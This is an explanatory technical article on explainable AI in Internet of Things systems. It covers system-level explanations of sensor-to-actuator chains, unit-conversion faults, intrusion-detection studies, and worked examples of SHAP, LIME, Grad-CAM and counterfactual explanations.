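# Explainable AI for Trust and Transparency in the Internet of Things

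## What does it mean to explain an AI decision in the Internet of Things?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked physical devices with sensors and some computing power, which report on their surroundings or act on them. Examples include heart monitors, soil probes, vibration sensors on factory motors and home thermostats. Many of these devices now supply streams of readings to machine-learning models, which turn them into alarms, forecasts and commands. A person can read some of these models in full, but not a deep neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Engineers call such a network a black box. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs.

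### From thermometer to fan

A room with a fan can illustrate the usual parts of an IoT system. A thermometer takes a reading every minute and sends it by radio to a gateway, a device that collects messages from nearby sensors, often translates them, and passes them on. The gateway forwards the reading to an edge node (sometimes called a fog node), a computer in or near the building that processes data without sending it to a distant data centre. A model on the edge node forecasts how warm the room will be in ten minutes, and a control rule turns that forecast into a fan speed. The fan is the actuator, the component that physically carries out the command. A cloud service in a remote data centre stores the history and occasionally trains a new version of the model on it.

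Real installations vary. *Explainable AI in IoT* (Moss et al., 2025), a survey of the field, divides the architecture into sensing, network, middleware (the software that manages the devices), gateway and application layers. Some systems have no actuator and only make a recommendation to a human.

Georgiades (2026), in *IoXT*, a proposal for building explanation into connected systems from the start, uses the same temperature-and-fan example and writes it as two equations. In slightly simplified form they are:

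*v* = Π(*M*(*N*(*T*)), *C*)

*T*′ = *F*(*T*, *v*, *d*)

Here *T* is the temperature reading, *N* is everything the network and preprocessing do to it, and *M* is the model. The control rule Π sets the fan speed *v* using the model's output and context *C*, such as whether anyone is in the room. The second equation gives the later temperature *T*′, which depends on the earlier temperature, the fan speed and disturbances *d*, such as an open window. The model's output therefore partly determines its next input.

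The model is one of several terms in the first equation. An accurate explanation of *M* may not explain the fan's behaviour if, for example, the gateway converted the units wrongly or the control rule caps the speed at night. Explaining why the model gave its output is therefore different from explaining why the whole system acted as it did, which Georgiades calls a system explanation. A system explanation has to cover which sensor supplied the reading and when, what happened to the reading in transit, which versions of the model and the rule were active, and whether the fan carried out the command.

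### What counts as an explanation

Kök, Okay and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* that "explanation" is hard to define, and that researchers still disagree about both its definition and what makes an explanation good. A workable definition is an account of why a model gave an output or why a system acted, in terms a particular person can use. Four distinctions make this definition more precise.

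**Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations.** Suppose the fan's forecast comes from a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the room is above 26 °C and whether it has warmed in the last ten minutes. The tree is an interpretable model because the questions that produce the forecast also explain it. If a neural network makes the forecast, somebody has to run a separate method on the trained network to get a post-hoc explanation. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which divides the model's output among its inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near a single input. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly.

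Researchers disagree about whether IoT systems can avoid that risk by using interpretable models. Karras, Giannaros and colleagues (2026) argue in *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems* that post-hoc methods are the only viable choice where accuracy matters. They point out that sensor data depend on time and on combinations of readings. A linear model needs a separate term for each combination it takes into account, and 50 sensors yield 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and more than 2.1 million groups of five. Many developers also start from a pre-trained model whose architecture they cannot change.

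The phrase "only viable" is too strong. Hoenig, Holland and Nanor (2025) compared models for intrusion detection, the task of flagging likely attacks in network traffic, and found that decision trees came within 2% of the best neural networks and took by far the least time to train and test. Kök and colleagues describe an earlier comparison on a standard intrusion benchmark in which a decision tree was more accurate than the more complex classifiers tested. Both results concern network traffic. Karras and colleagues' argument is stronger for camera images or raw vibration signals, and a developer would have to try both kinds of model on the task to know how much accuracy they would lose by using the readable one.

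A local explanation covers one decision. For example, a fan sped up at 14:10 because the temperature had risen two degrees since 14:00. A global explanation covers the model overall, for instance that its forecasts depend heavily on recent temperature and hardly at all on the day of the week. An input that matters little on average may decide a particular case, so a ranking of inputs computed over all patients gives limited help to a doctor looking at one patient's alarm.

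**Transparency and auditability.** A model is transparent when people can understand how it works. A system is auditable when someone who was not there can later establish what happened. Georgiades describes this as tracing an action back through the decision, the state of the model and the path the data took to the original timestamped readings. A fan that follows one published rule but keeps no log is transparent but not auditable. A fan controlled by an opaque network is auditable if every reading, model version and command is on file, because an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events even without understanding why the network produced its output.

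**Trust and trustworthiness.** Trust is an attitude, here the resident's willingness to leave the fan alone. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and depends on whether it keeps the room at a safe temperature and fails in ways that people can catch. A resident may trust a fan whose thermometer hangs in direct sunlight, or distrust one that has worked properly for years. The 2026 survey *Intrusion Detection under Incomplete Information* reports that many studies conflate the two by assuming that providing an explanation makes a system trustworthy. An explanation by itself can change only trust. The system improves when somebody acts on the explanation, for example by moving the thermometer out of the sun. Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which is high when the system is likely to be right and low when it is likely to be wrong.

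### Who asks, and what they ask

People want the same device's decisions explained for different reasons. Moss and colleagues list designers who check a model for fairness, administrators and managers who check compliance, data scientists who improve a product, and users and domain experts who decide whether to believe an output. These four groups cover most of the cases that matter for connected devices.

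| Who asks | Question about the fan | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model respond to temperature, or to something that merely goes along with it, such as the time of day? | A global explanation, plus local explanations of the model's mistakes |
| Operator | Why did the fan in room 12 stop at 14:10, and should I look at the sensor, the network or the motor? | A system explanation that names the device at fault |
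| Resident or patient | Why is it blowing on me when I am cold, and how do I turn it down? | A plain sentence and a working control |
| Auditor | Which reading, model version and rule set the speed on 3 March, and who approved them? | Records from the time of the event |

A chart of input scores might satisfy the developer but would do little for the other three. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (2026), which concerns software that blocks suspicious traffic from household and office devices, argues that telling administrators a feature has a high normalised weight is of little use. They need to know that a camera has been sending an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations, or that a thermostat has been contacting outside services it has no reason to use. Karras and colleagues describe using large language models to explain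 the same scores to a farmer and an engineer in terms familiar to each. They add that someone must check the text against the original scores, because fluent wording can misrepresent what the model did.

Some AI decisions need no explanation. Drawing on earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, Kök and colleagues say people can reasonably do without one when the burden of explaining outweighs the benefit, when mistakes do little harm, or when the problem is so well studied and tested in practice that nobody doubts the answer. Mistakes by an AI-controlled fan probably do little harm in a bedroom, but they could do serious harm if the fan cools a hospital incubator.

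### From "intelligibility" to explainable AI

Researchers wanted explanations from sensor-driven systems well before the current methods existed. Kök and colleagues trace the general problem to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reason from stored knowledge. For connected devices, a better starting point is Bellotti and Edwards's 2001 paper, *Intelligibility and Accountability*. It discusses "context-aware" systems, which sense things such as location, sound or the presence of people and act on what they infer. Bellotti and Edwards argued that such systems must be intelligible, meaning that a user should be able to see what the system has inferred, from what evidence, and how it is acting on that inference.

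Bellotti and Edwards give the example of a woman in a hot room who sees that the thermostat is set reasonably and concludes that the air conditioner is broken. She can work this out because the setting is visible and she knows roughly how the machine operates. If she didn't know where the thermostat was, or if it had no display, the air conditioner might run just as well, but she could no longer diagnose it. Bellotti and Edwards also insist that explanation should come with control. A sensor can measure a room's temperature, but only the people in the room can judge that it is too hot, perhaps because one of them has just come back from a run.

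The essay was a reply to a software design by Dey, Salber and Abowd that separated applications from the components that did the sensing and inferring. Bellotti and Edwards objected that an application built this way cannot access the inferences behind its own behaviour, so it cannot usefully explain them to users. Much the same objection applies today to a phone app that displays a fan speed chosen by a model in another company's cloud.

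Interest in explaining machine learning grew sharply from 2016, when LIME appeared, and SHAP followed in 2017. These methods spread partly because developers could apply them to many kinds of model without redesigning the product. They also dealt with a model's inputs and outputs, a narrower concern than Bellotti and Edwards's earlier question of what a person needs to deal with a whole installation.

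Two surveys of XAI in the IoT appeared in 2022, one by Kök and colleagues and the other, *Explainable AI over the Internet of Things (IoT)*, by Jagatheesaperumal, Pham and colleagues. Both groups described their survey as the first of its kind. Jagatheesaperumal and colleagues organised the field by use, into network security, medical devices, industry and cities, and noted that the limited resources of smart devices had held back XAI in the IoT. Kök and colleagues tabulated 37 studies, of which 31 used post-hoc explanations, 13 used SHAP or another method based on Shapley values (a concept from game theory), and 8 used LIME. Healthcare, industry and security each accounted for seven studies. The table also includes work on credit scoring, share prices and a game-playing agent tested on Ms. Pac-Man, so it is better evidence of researchers' habits than of what connected devices in service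 can explain.

### The commonest methods and uses in recent surveys

Those habits have since become more entrenched, at least in security, where reviewers have counted most carefully. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Environments*, a systematic review, covers 48 studies. Of the 44 that used some form of XAI, 38 used SHAP. In the 2022 table by Kök and colleagues, the corresponding figure for security was three out of seven. The samples differ and the earlier one is tiny, but selection alone probably doesn't explain a rise from under half to 86%. *Intelligent defense at the edge* reports only post-hoc explanation methods in the journal articles it reviews on the same task, published from 2020 to 2026. The literature is also large, and *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks* began with 4,328 records and kept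 129 studies. This doesn't show that SHAP explains network attacks better than the alternatives, since researchers choose a popular method partly because earlier papers used it and reviewers recognise it.

Outside security, the surveys of 2025 and 2026 are a better guide to the range of uses than to how common each use is, because each survey's search terms shape what it finds. Karras and colleagues searched for work on smart cities, smart agriculture and federated learning (training a shared model across many devices without pooling their raw data), so cities and farms dominate their account. Moss and colleagues cover a wider range, but they also give cybersecurity its own section and treat SHAP and LIME as the core post-hoc tools. Their other cases include factory systems that trace a predicted breakdown to excessive torque, a tool that reports when humidity has distorted a low-cost temperature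 sensor's readings, and a home system that tells residents it adjusted the thermostat because of past occupancy. On farms, an irrigation platform called Vital uses decision trees to link sprinklers to soil-moisture thresholds, and texts the farmer the reason each time it waters.

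## Why is a connected system harder to explain than a single model?

A method that explains a single model needs the model, its input and sometimes a sample of other inputs for comparison. In a connected system, that input has already passed through several devices, and the output must pass through more before anything moves. Georgiades writes the whole path as a chain, of which the fan equations above are one instance:

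*e* —S→ *x* —N→ *z* —M→ *ŷ* —Π→ *a* —A→ *e*′

The lower-case letters stand for conditions or data, and each capital stands for whatever turns one into the next. The table below defines them and follows one case along the chain. On a winter night, a thermometer in an unheated storeroom reads 41 °F, which is 5 °C. The model and the fan's control rule both work in Celsius. A working gateway converts the reading, but a faulty one passes it on as 41 °C.

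| Symbol | Meaning | Working gateway | Faulty gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | The physical surroundings | Air at 5 °C | Air at 5 °C |
| S | Sensing | Thermometer | Thermometer |
| *x* | The sensor's reading | 41 °F | 41 °F |
| N | Communication and preprocessing | Converts the number and the label | Changes only the label |
| *z* | What reaches the model | 5 °C | 41 °C |
| M | The model | Forecasts the temperature in ten minutes | The same |
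| *ŷ* | The model's output | 5 °C | 41 °C |
| Π | The policy, or control rule | Full speed above 30 °C, off below 20 °C | The same |
| *a* | The command | Off | Full speed |
| A | The actuator | Fan stays still | Fan draws in outside air |
| *e*′ | The surroundings a little later | Air still at about 5 °C | Colder air |

### A fault that attribution cannot find

Suppose an engineer asks why the fan is running and computes a feature attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to the output. The model is very simple and forecasts the temperature by adding ten minutes of the recent warming trend to the current temperature. The storeroom averages 20 °C with no trend, so the average forecast is 20 °C. SHAP divides the difference between that average and the actual forecast of 41 °C among the inputs, assigning all 21 degrees to the current temperature and none to the trend.

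This is a correct account of the model. The engineer would get the same scores if the storeroom really were at 41 °C, because SHAP works from M and *z*, which are identical in both cases. A more accurate attribution method would not reveal the fault. To find it, the engineer has to compare *z* with *x*, or take a second thermometer into the room.

The fan's effect on the room makes the mistake harder to notice. As cold air comes in, the thermometer falls from 41 °F to 37 °F and the gateway passes on 37 °C. An operator watching the dashboard would see a hot room cooling down, apparently because the fan is working. When the room reaches 32 °F and water can freeze, the model receives 32 °C and the rule still calls for full speed.

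Owners of home systems have run into the same fault. In *Newbie Here, Changing From C to F*, a discussion on the user forum for the Homey home-automation hub, a user reported that a sensor showed 75.2 °F while the hub's app showed 167 °F. The user suspected that the hub was treating the reading as Celsius and converting it to Fahrenheit again, which is consistent with the numbers, since 75.2 °C is 167.4 °F.

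### Five kinds of evidence

Georgiades sorts the evidence in a system explanation into five kinds: data, communication, model, decision and action. For the storeroom, the data evidence is the original reading of 41 °F, with its source, its time and the sensor's calibration. Communication evidence, where the gateway's mistake would appear, includes lost, delayed, duplicated or reordered messages, as well as averaging, filtering and unit conversion.

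Model evidence includes the version in use, its input and output, and any attribution. Decision evidence includes the control rule and its context, and would show why a forecast of 41 °C led to full speed instead of half speed. Records up to the command can be identical for a jammed fan and a working one, so action evidence is also needed to show whether the fan received the command, whether it turned, and what happened to the room afterwards.

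SHAP and LIME therefore supply part of one of the five kinds of evidence. They are still necessary when the model received the right number but produced a strange forecast.

### What can happen to a reading on the way

Connected systems mix sensors that differ in units and timing. Hussain, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Malicious Traffic Detection in IoT Healthcare Environment*, simulated a two-bed intensive care unit with nine patient devices per bed and seven sensors for the room. Air temperature has a range of −20 to 70 °C and body temperature a range of 0 to 120 °F, so a value of 60 without its unit could be either. The heart monitor transmits every second and the blood-glucose meter every ten minutes, so a model that uses the latest value from each may combine a current pulse with a glucose level from nine minutes ago. An attribution scores both inputs but doesn't show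 how old they are.

Late and missing messages cause a similar problem. If a radio link drops, some gateways keep repeating the last value they received. The model can therefore receive 22 °C every minute whether the room temperature is steady or the sensor has sent nothing for an hour. Georgiades points out that two inputs with nearly the same value can differ in origin and reliability.

Information can also disappear when one piece of software translates another's messages. *WTH is going on here?*, a thread on the forum for the home-automation platform Home Assistant, describes a Honeywell thermostat that shows 72 °F on the wall and 22 °F in the app. The thermostat communicates over the Z-Wave radio protocol and sometimes switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius. According to one contributor, Home Assistant took the unit from the target temperature, which was in Fahrenheit, and applied it to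 the measured temperature, which arrived in Celsius.

Three components contributed to that fault. Honeywell's thermostat changed units. Z-Wave JS, the driver software between the thermostat and Home Assistant, requested Celsius when the owner had set no preference. Home Assistant did not handle the change. The driver's developers fixed their part in a later version, and a contributor noted that the Home Assistant bug remained. The fault can't be attributed to a single component, because correct behaviour by any of the three would have prevented the wrong display.

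It can also be hard to find someone responsible for an answer when a system has several suppliers. In *Change create issue?*, another Home Assistant thread, a user installs updates and finds that thermostats at 71 °F now appear as 22 °F. One reply points to the release notes, another to the author of the software that connects the thermostats, and a third to a similar report from a month earlier that the maintainer had not answered.

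Hospitals face the same difficulty, with more at stake. Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues (2026) note in *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection in connected healthcare* that the traffic from one incident may cross a hospital network, a cloud service and a medical-device gateway, all run by different organisations. Privacy rules often prevent those organisations from sharing raw logs. Karras and colleagues also list unclear data origins and responsibility among the problems of distributed systems. They found that only a minority of studies try to establish causes in settings with many sensors.

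### Why the time of the event matters

In Georgiades's full version of the chain, almost every symbol has a subscript *t* for time. The explanation of an action at time *t* depends on the state of the whole system at that moment:

*X*ₜ = {Sₜ, Nₜ, Mₜ, Πₜ, Aₜ, Cₜ}

The context *C* includes the system's configuration. Any member of the set can change after the event. Suppose a resident complains about the fan on 3 March, the supplier retrains the model on 10 March, and an engineer investigates on 12 March. If the engineer feeds the old reading into the new model and runs SHAP, the scores will describe a decision that the system never made. A recalibrated sensor or a reconfigured gateway would cause the same error. Georgiades therefore treats the timestamp as part of the explanation.

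Timestamps can be wrong. If a gateway's clock is three minutes fast, the gateway may record a 14:10 reading as 14:13, while the edge node correctly records the resulting command at 14:11. The command then appears to come before the reading that caused it. Georgiades recommends recording how far off each clock could be and allowing for that when putting events in order.

Explaining a connected system also requires some evidence to be recorded while the system is running. An engineer can run an attribution method on a stored model and input months later, but cannot be certain which gateway setting was active at the time if no device recorded it.

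### A study of connected medical devices

Georgiades's main example of evidence from several layers is a 2025 study with Faisal Hussain on detecting attacks in medical networks. Georgiades and Hussain used fields from individual packets, whereas many intrusion detection systems use flow statistics, which are totals for a connection such as packets sent, bytes sent and duration. Some of the fields describe the packet, such as its length and timing. Others come from MQTT, a protocol in which devices publish readings to a central server, called a broker, that distributes them. The researchers also kept the message content, which includes the device's reading.

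They used data from the simulated intensive care unit, covering normal operation and three attacks: malformed messages, a flood of traffic, and SlowITe, which ties up the broker by holding connections open. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and used SHAP to rank the fields in each of the four scenarios. Thirteen of the 52 fields ranked in the top 20 in all four. They then trained six types of classifier separately on all 52 fields, on those 13, and on 13 chosen at random. For most classifiers, the SHAP-selected fields gave about the same accuracy as the full set and took less time to train and run. The random selections did worse.

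The MQTT message type, header flags and content were influential in all four scenarios, and ordinary flow totals contain none of them. The most important fields also varied by attack. TCP acknowledgement numbers and header lengths were critical for malformed messages, while network addresses mattered most for SlowITe. In a further analysis with a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), certain packet lengths raised the predicted probability of attack when they occurred with particular message content, a combination that an analyst could not see from the total number of bytes alone.

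Georgiades and Hussain did not train a detector on flow statistics for comparison, so their study does not measure how much information the summaries hid. There was also little room for improvement on this simulated unit. Hussain and colleagues' earlier random forest missed 117 of 23,989 attack records and wrongly flagged 49 of 32,620 normal ones, using ten timing, packet and MQTT fields and no message content.

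Some of the influential fields may reflect the laboratory setup more than the attacks themselves. They include source and destination addresses and, for the traffic flood, the time since recording began. In a simulation where particular machines launch the attacks, a model can recognize an attack by its address. Almohammadi and colleagues demonstrated this danger on a different medical dataset, where machine identifiers and stand-ins for time produced perfect but meaningless accuracy. SHAP can correctly show that a model relies on an address, and the model can still be useless in another hospital. The review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* also notes that the simulated unit's devices are all virtual and that it covers relatively few kinds of attack, which further limits its value as a test.

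Direct comparisons provide better evidence for combining layers. *Intrusion Detection System for Healthcare Systems Using Medical and Network Data* (2020) used more than 16,000 records of normal traffic and attacks that intercept messages between devices. Adding patients' readings to network data improved detection by 7% to 25% in some cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Intrusion Detection Systems for Healthcare 5.0* includes a similar experiment, in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. But combining layers does not guarantee success. Almohammadi and colleagues' detector also used both kinds of data, and it caught every attack that altered readings but missed most of those in which an attacker impersonated a device.

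These comparisons measure detection. They support the claim that each layer holds information the others lack, but a person investigating an alarm might still struggle to use that information.

### Would ordinary logs be enough?

Engineers traced faults through networks long before explainable AI, using logs, performance measurements and records that follow a request from one program to the next. The home thermostats suggest that these methods can work well. Contributors to the Home Assistant thread found the fault without an attribution method. They compared the wall display with the app, noticed that 22 °C is about 72 °F, and worked out which software had kept the wrong label. One suggested treating any indoor value below 40 as Celsius. A similar check that rejected 41 °C in an unheated storeroom in winter would have stopped the fan.

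Ordinary logs can also contain the detail needed to find a fault. A log line in *[ST Edge] Issues with Temperature capabilities on Z-Wave devices*, a thread for users of the SmartThings home platform, includes both the value 74.8 and the scale, Fahrenheit. An engineer who compared such a line with the model's input would find the storeroom fault immediately. Georgiades accepts that the separate concerns are not new and treats existing network-management and messaging protocols as precedents.

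But the logs have to exist. The Home Assistant user's thermostat misreported intermittently, and the user was advised to capture debug logs while it was happening because developers were unlikely to fix the problem without them. The logs also have to be matched. If each supplier logs only its own component, someone has to connect a reading in one file to a command in another. Without a shared identifier, they have to rely on timestamps from clocks that may disagree.

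Fault diagnosis also assumes that something is broken. A resident may be cold because the fan is correctly following a rule to clear stale air, and a search for faults will find nothing. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) separates fault diagnosis from explanation for this reason, noting that a system may detect and analyse its own faults without explaining anything to its users. It also argues that disclosing internal processes is not an explanation, because the user still has to make sense of them. A full log of the ventilation system is more complete than "the air was stale" but much less useful to the resident.

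Researchers have proposed systems that produce such explanations themselves. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes a framework that adds a layer with a simplified model of the whole system and uses that model to derive chains of cause and effect. These designs have seen little practical use. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches were still conceptual, with no accepted standard for evaluating them. Georgiades's proposal, too, consists of definitions and requirements and includes no experiment.

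Keeping evidence from the whole path is therefore much easier to justify than creating a new architecture or protocol. A developer could get much of the benefit by adding units, timestamps, version numbers and a shared identifier to existing logs.

Linked logs still show only which readings fed into an action, and Georgiades cautions that this does not prove what caused it. For the storeroom, an engineer could test the cause by rerunning the versions of the model and rule that were active that night with 5 °C instead of 41 °C. If the command changes from full speed to off, the missing conversion made the difference. The test is simple only for the first command. After that, the fan has cooled the room, so the engineer would also need to estimate what the thermometer would have read if the fan had stayed off.

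## How are explanations computed from sensor and network data?

An engineer reruns the model with one number changed to find out whether the missing conversion started the storeroom fan. Many explanation methods automate this kind of test by changing a model's inputs, recording the effect on the output, and summarizing the results as a few scores or a rule.

An alarm in a cold room for food illustrates how explanations are computed. Three sensors report the temperature (*T*), the humidity (*H*) and the vibration of the cooling compressor (*V*). A model turns the readings into a score between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 0.60. On a normal day the room is at 4 °C and 60% humidity. One afternoon it reaches 10 °C and 90%, and the score rises to 0.80.

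### Dividing the score among the sensors

SHAP compares the scores the model gives when it has different subsets of the afternoon's readings. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills each gap with a stand-in value, which here is the normal day's reading.

| Readings known | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Temperature | 0.50 |
| Humidity | 0.20 |
| Temperature and humidity | 0.80 |

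Vibration never changes the score, so each row holds with or without *V*.

The effect of temperature depends on what the model already has. Adding it first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40. Adding it after humidity raises the score from 0.20 to 0.80, a gain of 0.60. Neither order is more natural than the other, so the Shapley value averages the gains over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

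The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. Here *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the readings in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs it equals 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when *S* holds one input, and 1/3 when *S* holds both of the others. For temperature, the four possible sets are nothing, *H*, *V*, and *H* with *V*:

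φ(*T*) = ⅓(0.50 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.80 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.50 − 0.10) + ⅓(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50

The same calculation gives 0.20 for humidity and 0 for vibration. The three contributions add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

These SHAP scores don't show that temperature and humidity interact. Temperature alone adds 0.40 and humidity alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally between them. A different model in which temperature always added 0.50 and humidity always added 0.20 would have the same SHAP scores. Temperature alone would set off the alarm in that model, where the score would be 0.60, but not in the cold room's model, where it would be only 0.50. An operator who has only the SHAP chart cannot tell which of the two models is running.

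*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, gives a mathematical justification for dividing the score this way. It uses earlier results in game theory to show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same.

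But that uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen how to treat unknown readings. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe three common choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The software can insert a fixed reference value, as in the cold room. It can insert readings from a sample of past data and average the results, regardless of whether the inserted readings fit the known ones. Or it can average only over past cases that match the known readings. The two averaging methods agree when the inputs are independent, but readings from sensors in the same room usually depend on one another.

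### Exact values and approximations

Three inputs form eight combinations. Each further input doubles the number, so 30 inputs form more than a billion. Software therefore has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of the model.

**KernelSHAP** turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on a selection of combinations and fits a formula with one coefficient per input. Each combination of *k* inputs out of *n* gets the weight

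(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of combinations of that size. The formula also has to match the scores with no inputs known and with all of them known. In the cold room, the six remaining combinations have equal weights, and the best fit is 0.50 for temperature, 0.20 for humidity and 0 for vibration. The fit is imperfect, since these coefficients put the score for temperature alone at 0.60 when the model gives 0.50. No other coefficients that add up to 0.70 have a smaller total squared error.

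KernelSHAP requires only sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs, so an engineer can use it on a supplier's cloud model without seeing the code. When the model has many input features, KernelSHAP has to sample combinations of them, so repeated runs may give slightly different explanations.

**TreeSHAP** works on decision trees and on models that add up many trees. When a tree splits on a known reading, the algorithm follows the matching branch. When the reading is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. If 90% of the training records at a split were below 8 °C, the colder branch gets a weight of 0.9. Repeating this for every combination of known and unknown readings would be slow, so *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a shortcut that tracks what proportion of the combinations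 reaches each leaf as the algorithm descends the tree. The resulting values are exact for this treatment of unknown readings. The method needs the full structure of the trees.

**Gradient-based SHAP** uses a neural network's gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. One simple model that produces the cold room's scores is

score = 0.10 + 0.40*t* + 0.10*h* + 0.20*th*

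where *t* rises from 0 at 4 °C to 1 at 10 °C, and *h* rises from 0 at 60% humidity to 1 at 90%. The gradient for temperature is 0.40 + 0.20*h*. Along a straight line from the normal readings to the alarm readings, *h* averages one half, so the gradient averages 0.50. The gradient for humidity is 0.10 + 0.20*t*, which averages 0.20. Both match the Shapley values.

The match isn't guaranteed. If the last term were 0.20*t*²*h*, the four scores in the table and their Shapley values would stay the same, but the gradients would average about 0.53 for temperature and 0.17 for humidity. GradientSHAP averages over lines that start from many past readings. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, passes contributions backwards through the network and treats its curved parts as straight. Both need access to the network's internal weights, which a supplier may refuse to provide.

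### LIME and the slope near one reading

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME. Near a given input, the method chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]²

Here *f* is the original model and each *z* is an altered copy of the input. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original input, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) generates 5,000 altered copies of each record by default.

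Suppose LIME fits a straight-line formula to the cold-room model above, using a small neighbourhood around the alarm reading of 10 °C and 90% humidity. There, one extra degree adds about 0.10 to the score, and one extra percentage point of humidity adds about 0.01. Multiplying those slopes by the full changes of 6 degrees and 30 points gives 0.90, but the score rose by only 0.70. LIME describes how the model responds near the alarm reading, while SHAP divides the 0.70 rise from a normal day's score between temperature and humidity.

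The size of the neighbourhood also affects the explanation. Suppose another model's output switches from 0 to 1 at 8 °C. If LIME samples only temperatures between 9 and 11 °C, the output never changes and temperature gets a coefficient of zero. A wider range that includes the switch makes temperature look decisive.

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It works on images if the software divides them into patches and replaces some with the average of their neighbours. Because LIME samples randomly, its explanations can vary between runs. Nanduri and colleagues found that its coefficients were steady for faults in a power system but varied more for the energy use of buildings near the boundaries between building types.

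LIME and SHAP can rank the same inputs differently. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied both to a model of loan defaults. Eight inputs appeared in both top tens, but the input ranked first by LIME was eleventh under SHAP. The two methods measure different things, so this disagreement doesn't show that either failed. A dashboard labelled "most important sensors" should therefore name the method behind the ranking.

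### Maps over images and signals

A camera image has thousands of pixels, and a separate importance score for each would be hard to use. For convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image or signal, engineers often use a class activation map. The map highlights the regions that supported a particular output.

A widely used version, Grad-CAM, weights each filter by the average gradient of the output with respect to that filter's responses. It then adds the weighted responses at each position and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose a network detects failing compressors from vibration recordings and divides a recording into five intervals. One filter's responses are 0, 0, 3, 1 and 0, and its weight is 0.5. Another's are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a weight of −0.2. The combined map is 0, 0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0, so an engineer would check the third interval first.

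Grad-CAM needs the network's internal responses as well as its gradients, but it does not require the particular arrangement of last layers that the original class activation map did. Both methods usually give a blurred map because the later layers of a network have far fewer positions than the original image or recording. The map shows where the evidence was, but not what it was. A highlighted motor might have looked hot, damaged, or simply familiar from the training photographs.

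### What would have stopped the alarm?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. It is usually found by searching for the smallest such change. In the cold-room model, the alarm would not have sounded if the temperature had been just below 8 °C with humidity still at 90%, or if humidity had been just below 70% with the temperature still at 10 °C. The temperature change is smaller relative to the rise since the normal day, at a third of the rise in temperature compared with two thirds of the rise in humidity.

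Counterfactual explanations are easier to act on than "temperature contributed 0.50". The search for a counterfactual can work with the model's outputs alone, though access to gradients usually makes it faster. But the smallest change to the data may be physically impossible. Cooling the air changes its relative humidity, so an operator can't necessarily lower the temperature and hold the humidity fixed. A counterfactual that alters the temperature at 14:09 but leaves 14:08 and 14:10 untouched looks more like a sensor glitch than a cooler room. Developers need to restrict the search to changes that the equipment can make and let related readings change together.

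A minimal reason is a set of readings that is just enough to guarantee the output. In the cold room, a temperature of 10 °C isn't enough alone, because the alarm would be silent at 60% humidity. Humidity of 90% isn't enough alone either. Together, the two readings guarantee the alarm whatever the compressor's vibration, so they form the minimal reason. An operator who saw the SHAP scores of 0.50 for temperature and 0.20 for humidity might treat humidity as secondary, although the alarm required both readings.

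*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a program that uses logic to find minimal reasons for a model's output. Both were applied to a tree-based attack detector on three mobile-network datasets, the largest with 478 inputs. VoTE-XAI gave shorter explanations that varied less between alarms of the same type. The two methods often selected different inputs, though VoTE-XAI did not miss any of SHAP's top-ranked ones. To guarantee minimal reasons, VoTE-XAI must examine the internal structure of the trees, so it works only on tree-based models. Another method, Anchors, generates decision rules for individual outputs.

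### Models that people can read

A developer could avoid these calculations by giving the cold room a short rule, such as "sound the alarm above 8 °C, or above 6 °C if humidity is over 85%". An engineer can read the rule, test it and change a threshold. Pratama and Tseng cite computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models of this kind because post-hoc explanations can fail. Hoenig and colleagues' results on intrusion detection suggest that using such models can sacrifice little accuracy.

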